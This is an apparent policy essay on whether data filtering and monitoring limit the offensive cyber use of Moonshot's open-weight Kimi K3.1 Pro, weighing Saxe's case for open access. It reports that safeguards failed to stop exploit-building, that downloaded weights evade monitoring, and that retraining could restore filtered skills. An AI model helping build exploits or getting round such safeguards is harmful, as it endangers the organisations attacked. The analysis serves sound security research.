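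An attacker could make up much of the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models by trying more often. If all the tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, a model that solves 81% of tasks within three attempts would succeed about 42% of the time on each attempt. It would need between four and five attempts to reach the unfiltered model's 90.5%. This estimate understates the filter's effect, because real tasks vary and some may be beyond the filtered model however often it tries. Still, for many flaws the filter probably adds a little computing time without seriously hindering an attacker.

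The most likely reason is that exploiting a flaw depends heavily on reading code, guessing what will go wrong and testing the guess. A good programming model learns all of this from ordinary programming. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on one test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. If the filter had removed those skills, there would have been little reason to use the model.

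A filter can do more when the skill depends on facts found only in specialised material. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that K3 had already been filtered this way by accident. An American official accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for attack work, so those answers would have contained few examples of it. Whether or not this explains K3's weakness, K3.1 Pro shows that such a weakness can last as little as about three months, the time between Moonshot's releases of the two models.

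The filter did better by Moonshot's stated aim. The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The released version also scored below DeepSeek's open model, which the unfiltered version would have beaten. So on this test, the release gave attackers nothing better than they could already download elsewhere. But this is one test, designed and run by the company whose release it justifies. The standard is also relative, so if every developer stays just behind the leaders and the leaders keep improving, downloadable models will keep getting more dangerous without any release breaking the rule.

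### What the filter may cost defenders

Defenders other than red teams also need working attacks. A software company with 400 suspected flaws can use them to decide which to repair first. If the 81% and 90.5% applied to those 400, the filtered model would confirm 324 and the unfiltered one 362. With the filtered model, 38 more flaws would go to a human expert or wait.

Removing security-related data may also have made Moonshot's model worse at analysing malware or hardening systems, because defensive and offensive knowledge overlap. This may be the larger drawback, and Moonshot's test could not detect it. Running both versions on defensive tasks would show whether it occurred. The filter would be worthwhile if it cut the attack score by 9.5 points and defensive skill by one, but hard to justify if it cut both equally.

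Filtering has one advantage over refusals for legitimate users, which is that the model's knowledge doesn't depend on how they introduce a request. A defender can't reduce it by mentioning permission. But a company can relax refusals for a vetted tester, while a tester who needs knowledge that was filtered out would have to train the model further or use another one.

Moonshot argues that open models improve security by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody else examines. Raj (2026), in *Can AI Make Anyone a Hacker?*, reports that five days after Moonshot announced its cuts, the French company Mistral released Large 4, a model designed to help organisations find weaknesses in their software.

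### After the download

By 4 November anybody could download the new weights from Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. When a criminal uses a closed model, its maker can close the account, look for similar requests from other users and change the safeguards for everyone the same day. Moonshot has no account to close when someone runs a downloaded model, and it never receives the requests. It can put better safeguards into its next model, but people who have the old files can keep using them and can modify the model, including its tendency to refuse.

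Refusals may be weak even before anyone changes them. In July AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or carry out offensive operations. The Decoder quotes the assessment's warning that the growing abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

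The model's size still allows some control over its use. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would take up about 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory. Many users will pay a company to run the model, and that company can monitor requests and ban customers. A banned customer can switch providers or rent machines and run the model privately, so monitoring and bans mainly stop people who lack the money or skill to do so, who may be the beginners AI helps most.

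Data filtering also keeps working after the model is downloaded, because every copy has the same gaps in knowledge. Further training could fill them, though this takes data, skill and money. The filter removed only a sixth of the improvement, so few attackers would have much reason to do this.

### Saxe's case for wide availability

Saxe concludes from the same facts that restricting closed models is a mistake. He argues that if capable open models exist anyway, the restrictions mostly hold back defenders. He proposes wide access with monitoring instead. Besides their numbers and their control of the software, he says, defenders have more computing power and a strong motive to adopt AI quickly, because they are already losing. In July 2026, he added that attackers had not transformed their operations even though models had been able to write convincing deceptive messages for years.

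Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would make attackers more capable in ways nobody could monitor, but he thinks it would be worse for companies in democracies to depend on Chinese models that run commands on their servers. Singapore's armed forces already depend on a Chinese model, since they built AEGIS on an earlier Moonshot release. But Saxe gives no evidence that such a model has ever acted against its users. His two proposals also need separate justifications, because the first relies on monitoring, which the second gives up.

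### One success and slow repairs

The best reply to Saxe is that outnumbering attackers doesn't help much if an attacker needs only one success. Suppose an organisation has 20 serious weaknesses and a 90% chance of repairing each before an attacker arrives. The chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A better model might raise the repair rate to 95%, but the chance that at least one remains would still be about 64%.

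This is incomplete, because an intruder needs only one way in but usually has to stay unnoticed afterwards for long enough to profit from it. If that takes five more steps, and defenders have an independent 30% chance of noticing each, they will notice at least one about 83% of the time. The reply is therefore strongest for organisations that nobody is monitoring.

Time is the bigger difficulty. An attacker can use a new model on the day it appears, while a defender has to find the flaw, wait for a repair and install it:

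days exposed = days until the repair is installed − days until a working attack exists.

Verizon reports a median repair time of 43 days. If an attack used to take 60 days to build, a typical organisation would have finished the repair 17 days before the attack was ready. If AI cuts the build time to two days and the repair time stays the same, the organisation is exposed for 41 days. The 60-day and two-day figures are hypothetical.

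### Which premises hold

Saxe's claim that open models are only a few months behind closed ones has fairly good support. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 much more reliable on long attack tasks than earlier open models and took this as a sign of rapid progress. But models a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* put K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models. TechInformed reports that K3 never gained full control on 41 tasks involving flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, while the best comparison models did so on an average of 20. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the public versions would have been less useful to an attacker than that gap suggests.

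The state-sponsored group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude, which is evidence against his expectation that skilled attackers will avoid monitored models. Anthropic caught that group, which supports the case for monitoring, but the OALABS intruder met very few refusals. Monitoring would have to work much better than it did in the OALABS case before wider access became safe.

His weakest premise is his hope that defenders will adopt AI quickly. Being under attack gives an organisation a motive to do so but not the staff or the money, and repairs became slower in 2025. Security companies and large software makers may well adopt it quickly, but many of their customers will not, and agents that scan thousands of targets look for those customers' systems.

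Saxe also says that stopping the spread of these abilities would require the US and China to cooperate in a way they have failed to on other issues. He is probably right that nobody can stop the spread, but governments and companies may be able to slow it. Moonshot made its cuts voluntarily. A week earlier, according to AsiaOne, China had proposed draft rules that would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find flaws.

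His advice to defenders is better supported. He wants them to use AI to fix the common faults that let intruders into most networks, such as administrator pages open to the internet, logins that need only a password, outdated software, accounts with too many privileges and logs that don't work. The NCSC found in November that the AI-assisted attacks it had seen exploited no new kinds of weakness. Fixing these faults would therefore help against attackers with closed models, open models or no AI, and most of the work doesn't require a model that can build an exploit.
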